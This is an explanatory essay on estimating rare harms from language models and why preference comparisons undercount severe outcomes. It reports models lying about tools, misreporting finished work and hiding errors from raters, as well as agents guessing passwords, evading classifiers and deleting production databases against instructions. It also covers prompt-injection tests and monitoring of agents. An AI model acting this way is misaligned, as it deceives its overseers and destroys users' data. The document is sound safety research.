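To find out how often a new model will misbehave, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. They have the new model write the next response and use automated graders to count failures of 20 kinds. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic. Their study at OpenAI covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

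| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 responses | Measured per 100,000 responses | Expected number in 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 645 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 414 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 70 |
| Disallowed content on violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 32 |
| Disallowed content on extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Disallowed content on self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 7 |

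In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something.

All of these failures are common enough to appear in a dataset of 100,000 pairs if its prompts resemble real traffic. But the categories distinguish failures by kind, not severity, so a failure on self-harm could be a minor lapse or contribute to a death. A developer who wanted to reduce the number of failures would work on fabrications first, because they are 87 times as common as failures on self-harm. The figures leave out business accounts, APIs and the coding tool Codex, so they provide little evidence about agents that can change a company's systems.

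Such forecasts are useful but not consistently accurate. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming no change. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

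The study also shows how large a sample must be to rule out an unknown problem. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 responses, they could be confident of catching it only if it occurred at least 2.9 times in 100,000 responses. The chatbot's one-in-100,000 failure would have only a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to occur in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%.

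Outside researchers can get rougher estimates without private data. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that failure rates measured on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, predicted the rates in its own traffic to within a factor of about 11 in 95% of cases. The rates themselves varied by a factor of about 10,000.

Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In a rarer case, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions in its monitoring.

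OpenAI has done the same for its internal coding agents on a larger scale. IT Brief UK reports that it monitored tens of millions of runs over five months and that no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. This is stronger evidence than a clean preference dataset could provide. But even if the monitor never missed anything, 30 million runs without such an alert would still be compatible with a rate of one incident of the highest severity in 10 million runs.

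A failure rate depends heavily on how the testers chose the situations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed one test of destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In coding sessions that began from a prepared transcript, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time. Testers choose such sessions because they are likely to go wrong, so neither figure estimates how often the model acts destructively in ordinary use.

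### Estimating rates too low to count

A developer can estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful response, instead of recording whether it did. Many prompts that a model almost always refuses still have a small chance of producing one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found prompts for which a harmful output appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

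Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict risks in a large deployment from a small test. If prompt *xᵢ* has probability *p*(*xᵢ*) of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output from *n* prompts, each used once, is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p(x_i)\big)$$

Much of this risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities. The researchers therefore forecast *p*ₙ, the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for large *n*,

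$$-\log(-\log p_n) \approx c + k \log n$$

where the constants *c* and *k* come from a line fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log *p*ₙ by the same amount.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce the instructions about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no poison instructions.

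Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. To avoid drawing many samples, they mostly calculated the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 prompts, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. The simpler model also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while their method did so 34% of the time.

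The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be riskiest in the test, and they assume people will use the model much as the testers did. A developer must also know which behaviour to look for.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 against prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent, also show risk concentrated in a few situations. When the model reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attacks on coding agents succeeded. If every attack had been equally likely to work, at least one of the 200 attempts per scenario would have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. The attacker had practised on these scenarios, so the success rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

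Other methods break a very small probability into larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which ordinary sampling is impractical. One of its methods scores how close an output comes to the rare event and sets rising thresholds for that score. If a tenth of the outputs pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the next, and so on through six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. No step requires an enormous sample. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) adapt similar techniques from statistical physics and chemistry. They observe that alignment training pushes undesirable responses towards the tails of the distribution. Successful training therefore makes the remaining failures harder to find by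 sampling.

A developer who knows which situations are risky can also collect better comparisons by sampling from them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns drug interactions, and the chatbot gives dangerous answers only to those prompts, one time in ten. A sample of 1,000 responses to such prompts would contain about 100 dangerous answers, whereas finding that many in ordinary traffic would take about 10 million responses.

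This solves the problem of dangerous answers being absent from the data, and it can partly compensate for the missing information about severity. Dangerous answers are 10,000 times as common in the special sample as in real use, so a developer who trains on it without correcting for this gives them extra weight. An event's probability limits how far it can move a win rate, so dangerous answers can move it further when they are more common in the data. But the extra weight depends on how the developer collected the sample, not on how harmful the answers are.

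### Judging an agent by how its run turned out

When an agent's actions have uncertain results, even a rater who sees everything that happened can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a coding agent can save 5 minutes per run by changing a live database without copying it first, but once in 500 runs this shortcut destroys 10,000 minutes of work. Like the file-deleting agent, it wins 499 out of 500 comparisons of finished runs with a careful agent but loses time on average. Each run saves 5 minutes and destroys an average of 10,000/500 = 20 minutes of work, for a net loss of 15 minutes.

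The raters judge every run correctly, since the shortcut did produce the better result 499 times. But if they take a good result as evidence of a good decision, they make a mistake that psychologists call outcome bias. Training on their labels then teaches the agent to keep taking a risky shortcut that usually works.

Now suppose a rater sees the command before its result and knows the risk. The shortcut saves 5 minutes but carries an expected loss of 20, so she prefers the careful agent in all 500 comparisons. Her label still records only which action is better, but it now depends on the size of the possible loss. If the work at risk were worth 1,000 minutes instead of 10,000, the expected loss would be 2 minutes, and she would prefer the shortcut.

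This works only if the rater knows roughly how likely a disaster is. The shortcut's break-even point is destroying the work once in 2,000 runs, so a rater who believed the risk was one in 5,000 would approve it. She won't necessarily learn the real risk from experience, because she would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. A developer who pools the logs of many runs can estimate the rate and give it to the raters. The developer could instead train on the measured harm from each run, if the algorithm doesn't cancel out the size of the harm, as GRPO's normalisation can.

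Raters can also check whether an action broke a rule without knowing how likely it was to cause harm. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, a user had told Opus 5 to "clean up the batch". Under a later system reminder, deleting data required explicit confirmation in the current turn, and earlier approvals did not carry over. The model considered the reminder, treated the user's earlier request as sufficient authorisation, and deleted all 120 jobs. A rater who read the reminder and the commands would see that the model had broken the rule, but one who looked only at the result might approve because the batch was gone as requested.

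Similar actions occur during training. Anthropic used automated summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's reinforcement learning. The behaviours it found included forbidden or potentially irreversible actions that the model took without checking with the user.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

Raters of advice usually have the opposite difficulty, because they judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters learn the consequences first. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, who could not see the products' features and had to ask the chatbot about them. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. Buying a product without the required feature had a utility of −1, buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a suitable product had a utility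 of up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

A larger language model played the shopper and chose which of two chatbots gave better service, either immediately after the conversation or after a simulation revealed more about the purchase. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice and trained on them with both conventional reinforcement learning and DPO.

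With immediate feedback, the chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose during training while the shoppers' true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. With feedback after the outcome, utility rose above zero, and the chatbot correctly told the shopper that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

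The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained with DPO on the two kinds of feedback:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The ratings collected before then would have given no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

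This is the closest experimental link between training on comparisons and harm to users. Both chatbots learned from comparisons, but their judges had different information, so the experiment shows that uninformed comparisons can train a model to mislead people. It doesn't test whether comparisons undercount severe harm, because the worst outcome was an unsuitable purchase, and such purchases were common.

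Hindsight wouldn't solve the database shortcut problem either. A judge who saw one simulated outcome would see a success 499 times in 500 and prefer the shortcut, just like the raters of finished runs. The judge would need a summary of thousands of simulated outcomes for each action, and the simulation would have to produce disasters at a realistic rate. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulation is still useful because the chatbot can't influence it with false claims. That protects against deception, but the judge won't learn of the risk if the simulation never produces a disaster.

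### What raters don't see

An agent's run can contain a disaster that the rater never notices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF when raters see only part of what happened. Let *J* be a policy's true average value and *J*_obs the average value that raters would infer from what they see. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate its runs and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

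$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

Even if the reward model learns perfectly from the raters' choices, training maximises *J*_obs instead of *J*. It may therefore select a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Apparent value minus true value must then be larger for the selected policy than for the best one, so the selected policy must have a higher *E*⁺, a lower *E*⁻, or both. The paper calls the first case deceptive inflation. For example, an agent might hide error messages so that a failed run looks successful. The second case is overjustification, in which a policy makes its good work more visible but does worse work as a result, perhaps because it spends so long documenting each step that it has less time for the task.

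Suppose the agent that takes the shortcut destroys the database but ends with a cheerful summary. If the rater reads only the summary, the run counts as a win. Ratings would fail in the same way, because a rater who believes the run saved five minutes will record a gain of five minutes.

The theorem describes what training rewards but doesn't predict how often models will deceive raters. Williams and colleagues found that the deployed model GPT-5.4 misrepresented whether it had completed its work in 259 of every 100,000 responses, in addition to the 207 in which it lied about tools. Their measurements don't show whether it learned to do this from raters who saw too little of its work.

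Their graders could read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. In a test on WildChat conversations, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error in the predicted rates of misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. So an evaluator who sees less doesn't always do much worse, although a destroyed database may leave no trace in either the reasoning or the answer.

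Users sometimes know about problems that raters missed. In another post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to look for signs in users' reactions that an earlier response didn't help them. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it works less well for the most severe harms, because a user who dies after following bad advice leaves no later reaction to analyze.

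### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. As Fortune (2025) reported, Lemkin said the agent deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes. The deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

A similar incident hit PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, on April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said that the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions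 not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

These cases confirm that agents can cause large losses while doing routine work. Estimating how often this happens would require a count of comparable runs that went well, which these cases can't provide. The severity also depended on more than the agent's decision. If PocketOS had kept a recent backup that the agent could not reach, the same command would have done much less damage.

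None of this evidence ties the deletions, or the misbehaviour measured in deployed models, to pairwise training. The link is a plausible hypothesis, because comparing finished runs would reward a shortcut that nearly always works, and Anthropic states that crowd workers help to improve its models by selecting the outputs they prefer, among other tasks. But an agent could learn the same recklessness from automatic tests that record only whether it completed a task, because a destroyed database would also count as one failure in those tests. An agent might also misread its instructions, or have access to systems it should never have been able to change.

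Developers can reduce destructive behaviour with the training methods they already use. Anthropic found that Opus 5 used tools recklessly much less often than earlier models, although it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did. Researchers could isolate the effect of pairwise labels by training two copies of an agent on the same runs, with destructive outcomes planted at a known rate. One copy would learn from comparisons of finished runs and the other from the measured harm in each run. If the first copy then destroyed data more often, that would be direct evidence that pairwise feedback undercounts rare harms.

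## Collecting the strength of preferences

A company that measures what each run of an agent saved or destroyed can train on those measurements. Nobody can measure the value of most chatbot answers this way, so a developer who wants to know how much better one answer is than another has to ask people or infer it from their behaviour. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum prove that knowing only the order of people's preferences is not enough, then ask raters to express the strength of their preferences as a price.

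### A medical error against two matters of style

Suppose two models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the first, which is worth 100 to the developer. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 each time. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 in total. If avoiding the error were worth only 0.3, every label would stay the same, but model B would be the right choice.

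The proof needs only two prompts and two models, with each model better on a different prompt. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their labels are identical, any method that learns only from labels must give both developers the same model, however many labels it collects, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

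The proof assumes that labels record the order without error. Developers could try to infer the strength of a preference from noisy choices, but Whitfill and Slocum object that most pairs get only one label. They also prove that the problem disappears if raters state, for every prompt and pair of answers, how much the improvement is worth in money. Fitting a reward to those amounts and maximising its average then always selects the preferred model. This result assumes that the value of money to a rater rises in proportion to the amount.

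### Asking raters for a price

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's preference data. The labelers marked the better answer and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the worse one. In a variant, they valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labelers reported that stating a price added only about 6% to 10% to the time per pair.

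The researchers then replaced DPO's objective with a squared error. If *w* is the stated value of getting answer *y*′ instead of *y*, their method, cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO), looks for the policy that minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i' \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)} - w_i\right)^2$$

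The first two terms give the score gap that the policy implies, as in DPO. CDPO pushes this gap towards the stated value, whereas IPO pushes every gap towards the same target. At the start of training, when all the gaps are zero, DPO gives every pair equal weight, while CDPO gives 500 times as much weight to an improvement worth 100 as to one worth 0.2.

The difference matters when the same gap must apply to several prompts. Suppose a developer must use one blend of models A and B for all three prompts. CDPO sets the gap to the average stated value, (100 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3, or about 33 in favour of model A. DPO sets it so that the predicted chance of A winning is one in three, which favours model B.

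Averaging can also help when people disagree. In the earlier Pell Grant example, a model trained with squared error would learn the message's average value of 3.2 per student, although the message wins only 20% of its comparisons.

The researchers divided each labeler's prices by that labeler's standard deviation so that people who name higher prices for everything don't dominate. If a labeler sees one disaster among 5,000 pairs, the price they name for avoiding it can't exceed about 71 after the division, however high it was before, because a higher price also raises the standard deviation. As that price rises, the labeler's other prices shrink towards zero. The division limits exaggeration, but also how much a real disaster reported by one labeler can count against everyone else's ordinary judgments.

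### What training on prices changed

The first experiment used this kind of blend. Two models differed on three prompts, and labelers gave an order and a price for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. A method counted as right if it favored the model the labeler preferred, or if the labeler was indifferent. CDPO was right in 90.3% of the 401 trials and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. The prices therefore helped predict people's overall choices, but the test can't show whether they matched the real consequences of the answers.

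Whitfill and Slocum ran a simulation in which a reward model supplied the true value of each answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model either on the exact difference in value between two answers (CDPO) or only on which answer was better (DPO). CDPO's average true reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The two methods ranked pairs with small differences in value about equally well, and CDPO's advantage came from pairs with larger differences.

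Training on the labelers' real prices gave more mixed results:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
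| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did about four points better when prices set the weights and 11 points worse on style, which is the tradeoff it was designed to make. Both methods were close to chance on unweighted pairs. The style figures equal 6/9 and 5/9, so that category may have contained very few pairs. The results also varied widely with the strength of the KL penalty, β. At β = 0.01, CDPO's price-weighted result was 75.6% against 47.2% for DPO, while at β = 0.25 both methods fell below 30%. CDPO had the better price-weighted result at all three settings tested, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

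Arena-Hard counts wins, so it can't show whether CDPO avoided more severe errors. On three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other.

The prices contain little evidence about catastrophes. Their distribution had a sharp peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. The researchers count this against the Bradley-Terry model, but that argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair, and value gaps between different pairs could follow any distribution. The thin tails matter more for rare harms. The researchers' example of a high price is 6.34, for a pair in which the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. Their example of a low price is 0.13, for a pair that concerned the wording of an answer about the nuclear family. The high price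 is about 50 times the low one, while the file-deleting agent's disaster must count at least 999 times as much as an ordinary run before training favours the safe policy.

The tails may be thin because ordinary conversations contain few dangerous answers, or because labelers didn't raise their prices enough when they saw one. The bonuses researchers paid labelers for agreeing with each other may also have discouraged extreme prices.

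### Graded labels and severity flags

Many datasets already record whether the preferred answer is slightly or much better than the other. Developers can turn these grades into margins by training on −log σ(*d* − *m*), where *d* is the winner's score minus the loser's and *m* is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin, training keeps pushing the two scores apart strongly until *d* reaches *m*, so a large enough margin could preserve a large gap between them.

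The difficulty is choosing *m*. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) spaces the grades equally by default, so the third grade gets three times the margin of the first. Its method combines margins with an estimate of how noisy the judgments on each prompt are. With a further correction for answer length, the method beat DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on another of 800, as judged by a reward model. Because the method changes several things at once, these gains can't be attributed to margins alone.

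Khorasani and colleagues also show that choices alone can't separate the stakes of a prompt from how noisily people judge it. Margins in fixed units could separate them, but only if the same prompt has at least two suitable comparisons, and most prompts in their data have only one.

A severity flag records the kind of harm separately from how strongly a rater feels about it. For example, a rater ticks "could cause serious injury", and the developer assigns a weight to that category. This lets a few experts choose the weight carefully and helps distinguish an answer that injures someone from one that offends them. InstructGPT's contractors ticked similar boxes, though only for evaluation.

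The weight still has to be large enough. The medical benchmark NOHARM counts a severe harm 24 times as much as a mild one. If the file-deleting agent's disaster counted as −24, the agent would still average +0.975 per run and look better than the safe policy. Claude's importance scores in Whitfill and Slocum's evaluation run only from 1 to 10. Any scale with a top category also gives everything in that category the same weight, whether one person dies or a thousand do.

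### Comparing two preferences

Raters can express strength without naming a number. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. If A is better than B by more than C is better than D, then

$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$$

and training uses the smaller gap as a margin for the larger one. The idea comes from MACBETH, a method in decision analysis that builds a numerical scale from judgments of this kind.

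Answers about how strongly people prefer one outcome to another can settle choices that a ranking alone leaves open. If A is better than B by more than B is better than C, then an even chance of A or C has a higher expected value than getting B for certain.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by language models. They used the scores to decide which preferences were stronger, then discarded the scores. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained with ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, according to a larger reward model. When GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger in a smaller dataset, the win rate was 62.2%. No people judged the strength of preferences, so the experiments don't show how well human raters would do.

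The researchers also used the scores to check how well each model had learned the size of the gaps. The correlation between learned and true gaps was 0.29 with ordinary DPO and 0.36 with the new method. A version that compared every preference with weaker ones picked the better answer 80.0% of the time, up from 71.2%, but its correlation with the true gaps fell to 0.24. A model can thus get better at ordering answers while its score gaps track the true gaps less closely.

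If avoiding a catastrophe, such as a lethal answer, is the strongest preference in the dataset, the labels show only that it is stronger than the next strongest. It could be twice as strong or 10,000 times as strong. The researchers also had to cap the margins because training was unstable without a limit.

### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Psychologists explain this with drift-diffusion models (*Preference Learning with Response Time*, 2025). In these models, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one of the two options, and the evidence accumulates faster when the options differ more in value.

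In theory, response times can measure large gaps better than choices can. Once a gap is large, choices barely change, but decision time keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the gap. If a decision takes 2 seconds at a gap of 5, it would take about 0.2 seconds at a gap of 50 and 0.002 seconds at a gap of 5,000. In practice, a rater spends far longer reading the answers and pressing a button, so the difference between those last two times would be impossible to detect.

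Response times could also help when raters disagree. Choices alone can't distinguish the two populations described earlier, in which half the people prefer output B but its average value is +1 in one and −1 in the other. People with more at stake should choose faster, and these are the people who favour B in the first population and those who oppose it in the second. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) develops a method that uses response times to recover the average preference without knowing who gave which label. The method assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, and standard datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

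*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. Sorting within each rater keeps a slow reader from looking indifferent. With simulated response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a Bradley-Terry model.

It did less well with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of language model answers labeled by 227 crowdworkers. The raters had also answered questions about their reasons and about several aspects of quality, which may have obscured the time they spent choosing. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried two other signs of strength. Using raters' statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which was not statistically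 significant. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

So consensus was the most useful sign of strength in this experiment, but it doesn't measure severity. Like preferences over preferences, the method also gives only the order of the gaps, so it doesn't show how large the largest gap is.

### Choices between lotteries

A standard gamble measures utility in the way that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggests. A person chooses between a sure outcome and a lottery with a probability *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. The questioner varies *p* until the person is indifferent, which means that

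$$u(\text{sure}) = p\,u(\text{best}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{worst})$$

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) used the method with 15 participants, who chose between sure amounts such as €30 and a chance of winning €5,000. If someone is indifferent between €30 and a 2% chance of winning €5,000, and the best and worst outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0, then €30 has a utility of 0.02.

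Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse what people's choices between lotteries over an agent's possible runs can reveal. If a person maximises expected value, unlimited data on these choices determine the total reward of each run, except for the scale's zero point and unit, which don't affect which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues also confirm that even error-free rankings of single runs are not enough to identify the best policy when outcomes involve chance.

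For the file-deleting agent, the question could be, "Would you save a minute if there were a small chance of losing four weeks' work?" A rater who counts the loss as 10,000 minutes is indifferent when the chance is 1 in 10,001. This question directly addresses the tradeoff the company faces. But a rater who can't distinguish a 1-in-10,000 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk could misstate the severity by a factor of ten.

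### How few numbers are enough

Asking every rater for the exact value of every output would be slow, and results from voting theory suggest it is unnecessary. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies voters who have ranked *m* options and can answer a few further questions. Voters can be asked for the value of an option, or whether one option is at least some number of times as good as another. If the number of questions per voter grows with the square of log *m*, the distortion stays below a constant, however many options there are.

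Binary search can estimate the strength of a voter's preferences without asking about every option. Suppose a voter has ranked 1,000 options and stated the value of their favourite. The questioner then finds the lowest-ranked option worth at least half as much. This takes about 10 questions, because each answer halves the part of the ranking left to search. Repeating this for a quarter, an eighth and so on down to about a thousandth takes 10 searches in total, or roughly 100 questions instead of 1,000. The answers give the value of every option worth more than a thousandth of the favourite to within a factor of two.

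The remaining options can be ignored. For any one option, the ignored values add up to at most a thousandth of the voters' total value for their favourites. Since the favourites are spread over only 1,000 options, some option must have an estimated total at least that large. Choosing the option with the highest estimated total therefore achieves at least a third of the best possible total.

If each answer is within a constant factor of the truth, the guaranteed limit on distortion rises by only a constant factor. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) presents a method that needs even fewer questions. With a fixed number λ of questions per voter, its distortion grows in proportion to *m*^(1/λ) or, if there are fewer voters than options, the number of voters raised to the same power. With a million voters and a million options, going from two questions to three reduces this growth term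 from 1,000 to 100.

The same approach could help one model serve many prompts, by treating prompts as voters and the model's capabilities as the options. For 100 capabilities, it would take about 50 questions per prompt. Developers would have to group similar prompts to keep the number of questions manageable, and put the answers for different prompts on a common scale.

The result is better suited to rare excellent outcomes than to rare disasters. It assumes that values are never negative, and distortion is a ratio measured from the worst outcome, so the file-deleting agent's loss barely affects it. A developer also has to know that a disastrous output is possible before asking anyone how bad it is.

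### Are the numbers reliable?

All these methods face Christiano's objection, from the post on comparisons, that people are better at comparing than at rating. If a rater's numbers are mostly noise, discarding them loses little information. Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who agree about which response is better can still give inconsistent scores. Automated judges show a similar pattern. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a reward model for robots correlated with people's judgments at 0.55 when it compared pairs and at 0.42 when it scored single examples.

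Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues for comparisons by reanalysing 480 chatbot responses. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had scored the responses as judge, and GPT-5 had supplied the reference scores. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.39. The judge gave 61% of the responses exactly 0.85, so its scores barely distinguished good answers from excellent ones. But when the judge gave two responses different scores, it favoured the one with the higher reference score 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that such judges are more useful for comparing answers than for measuring them.

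The figures don't show that asking for comparisons produces better information, because Sood derived the pairwise result from the same individual scores. The 73.6% also leaves out ties. Counting each tie as half right lowers it to 64.1%, close to the 63% that a correlation of 0.39 would imply if both sets of scores followed a normal distribution. In a smaller test on responses to the same prompts, the judge was right in 22 of 26 untied pairs, but 18 of the 26 included a response from a policy labelled "unhelpful". It was right in only four of the other eight.

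Sood limits the recommendation to questions about which model wins more often. He writes that win rates alone are insufficient for absolute guarantees, safety thresholds or cost-benefit calculations. A developer deciding whether an agent may delete files needs a cost-benefit calculation, even if the available numbers are poor.

People's comparisons are noisy too. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters judged 75 pairs a second time and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. When they had first called a response "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The sample is small, but the difference suggests that even a crude rating of strength contains some information.

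### Can raters price an extreme harm?

Prices are harder to interpret when an answer could kill someone. People can pay only what they have, and a labeler earning about $15 an hour can't offer $10 million to protect a stranger. The labeler might offer $50 to avoid an answer that would kill one person and $60 to avoid one that would kill a thousand. A reward model that fit those prices exactly would score the second answer only slightly lower. The proof that prices identify the best model doesn't apply here, because it requires the value of money to be proportional to the amount.

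Economists partly avoid this problem by asking what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Most people can afford $100, but their answers again depend on whether they can judge very small probabilities. When a loss has a known cost, as with destroyed files, the company can use that cost instead of asking raters to guess.

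Rough estimates can still be good enough. The file-deleting agent's disaster costs about ten times the break-even loss, so a rater whose estimate is off by a factor of nearly ten in either direction would still lead the company to the right decision. But a rater who responds only to each doubling of the damage, like those described earlier, would lead it to the wrong one. Developers could find out which kind of rater they have by asking raters to price failures whose costs the developers already know, from a few minutes to several weeks of lost work.

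## Risk-sensitive objectives and separate safety constraints

A developer who can't reliably measure how bad extreme harms are can change the training objective so that the worst cases get more weight than their frequency alone would give them. Financial firms and insurers already judge risks this way, and researchers have adapted their measures to language models. Other researchers measure harm separately from helpfulness and limit how much harm is allowed. Both approaches rely on scores from a reward or cost model, and those scores may already fail to reflect how bad a disaster would be.

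### Averaging the worst cases

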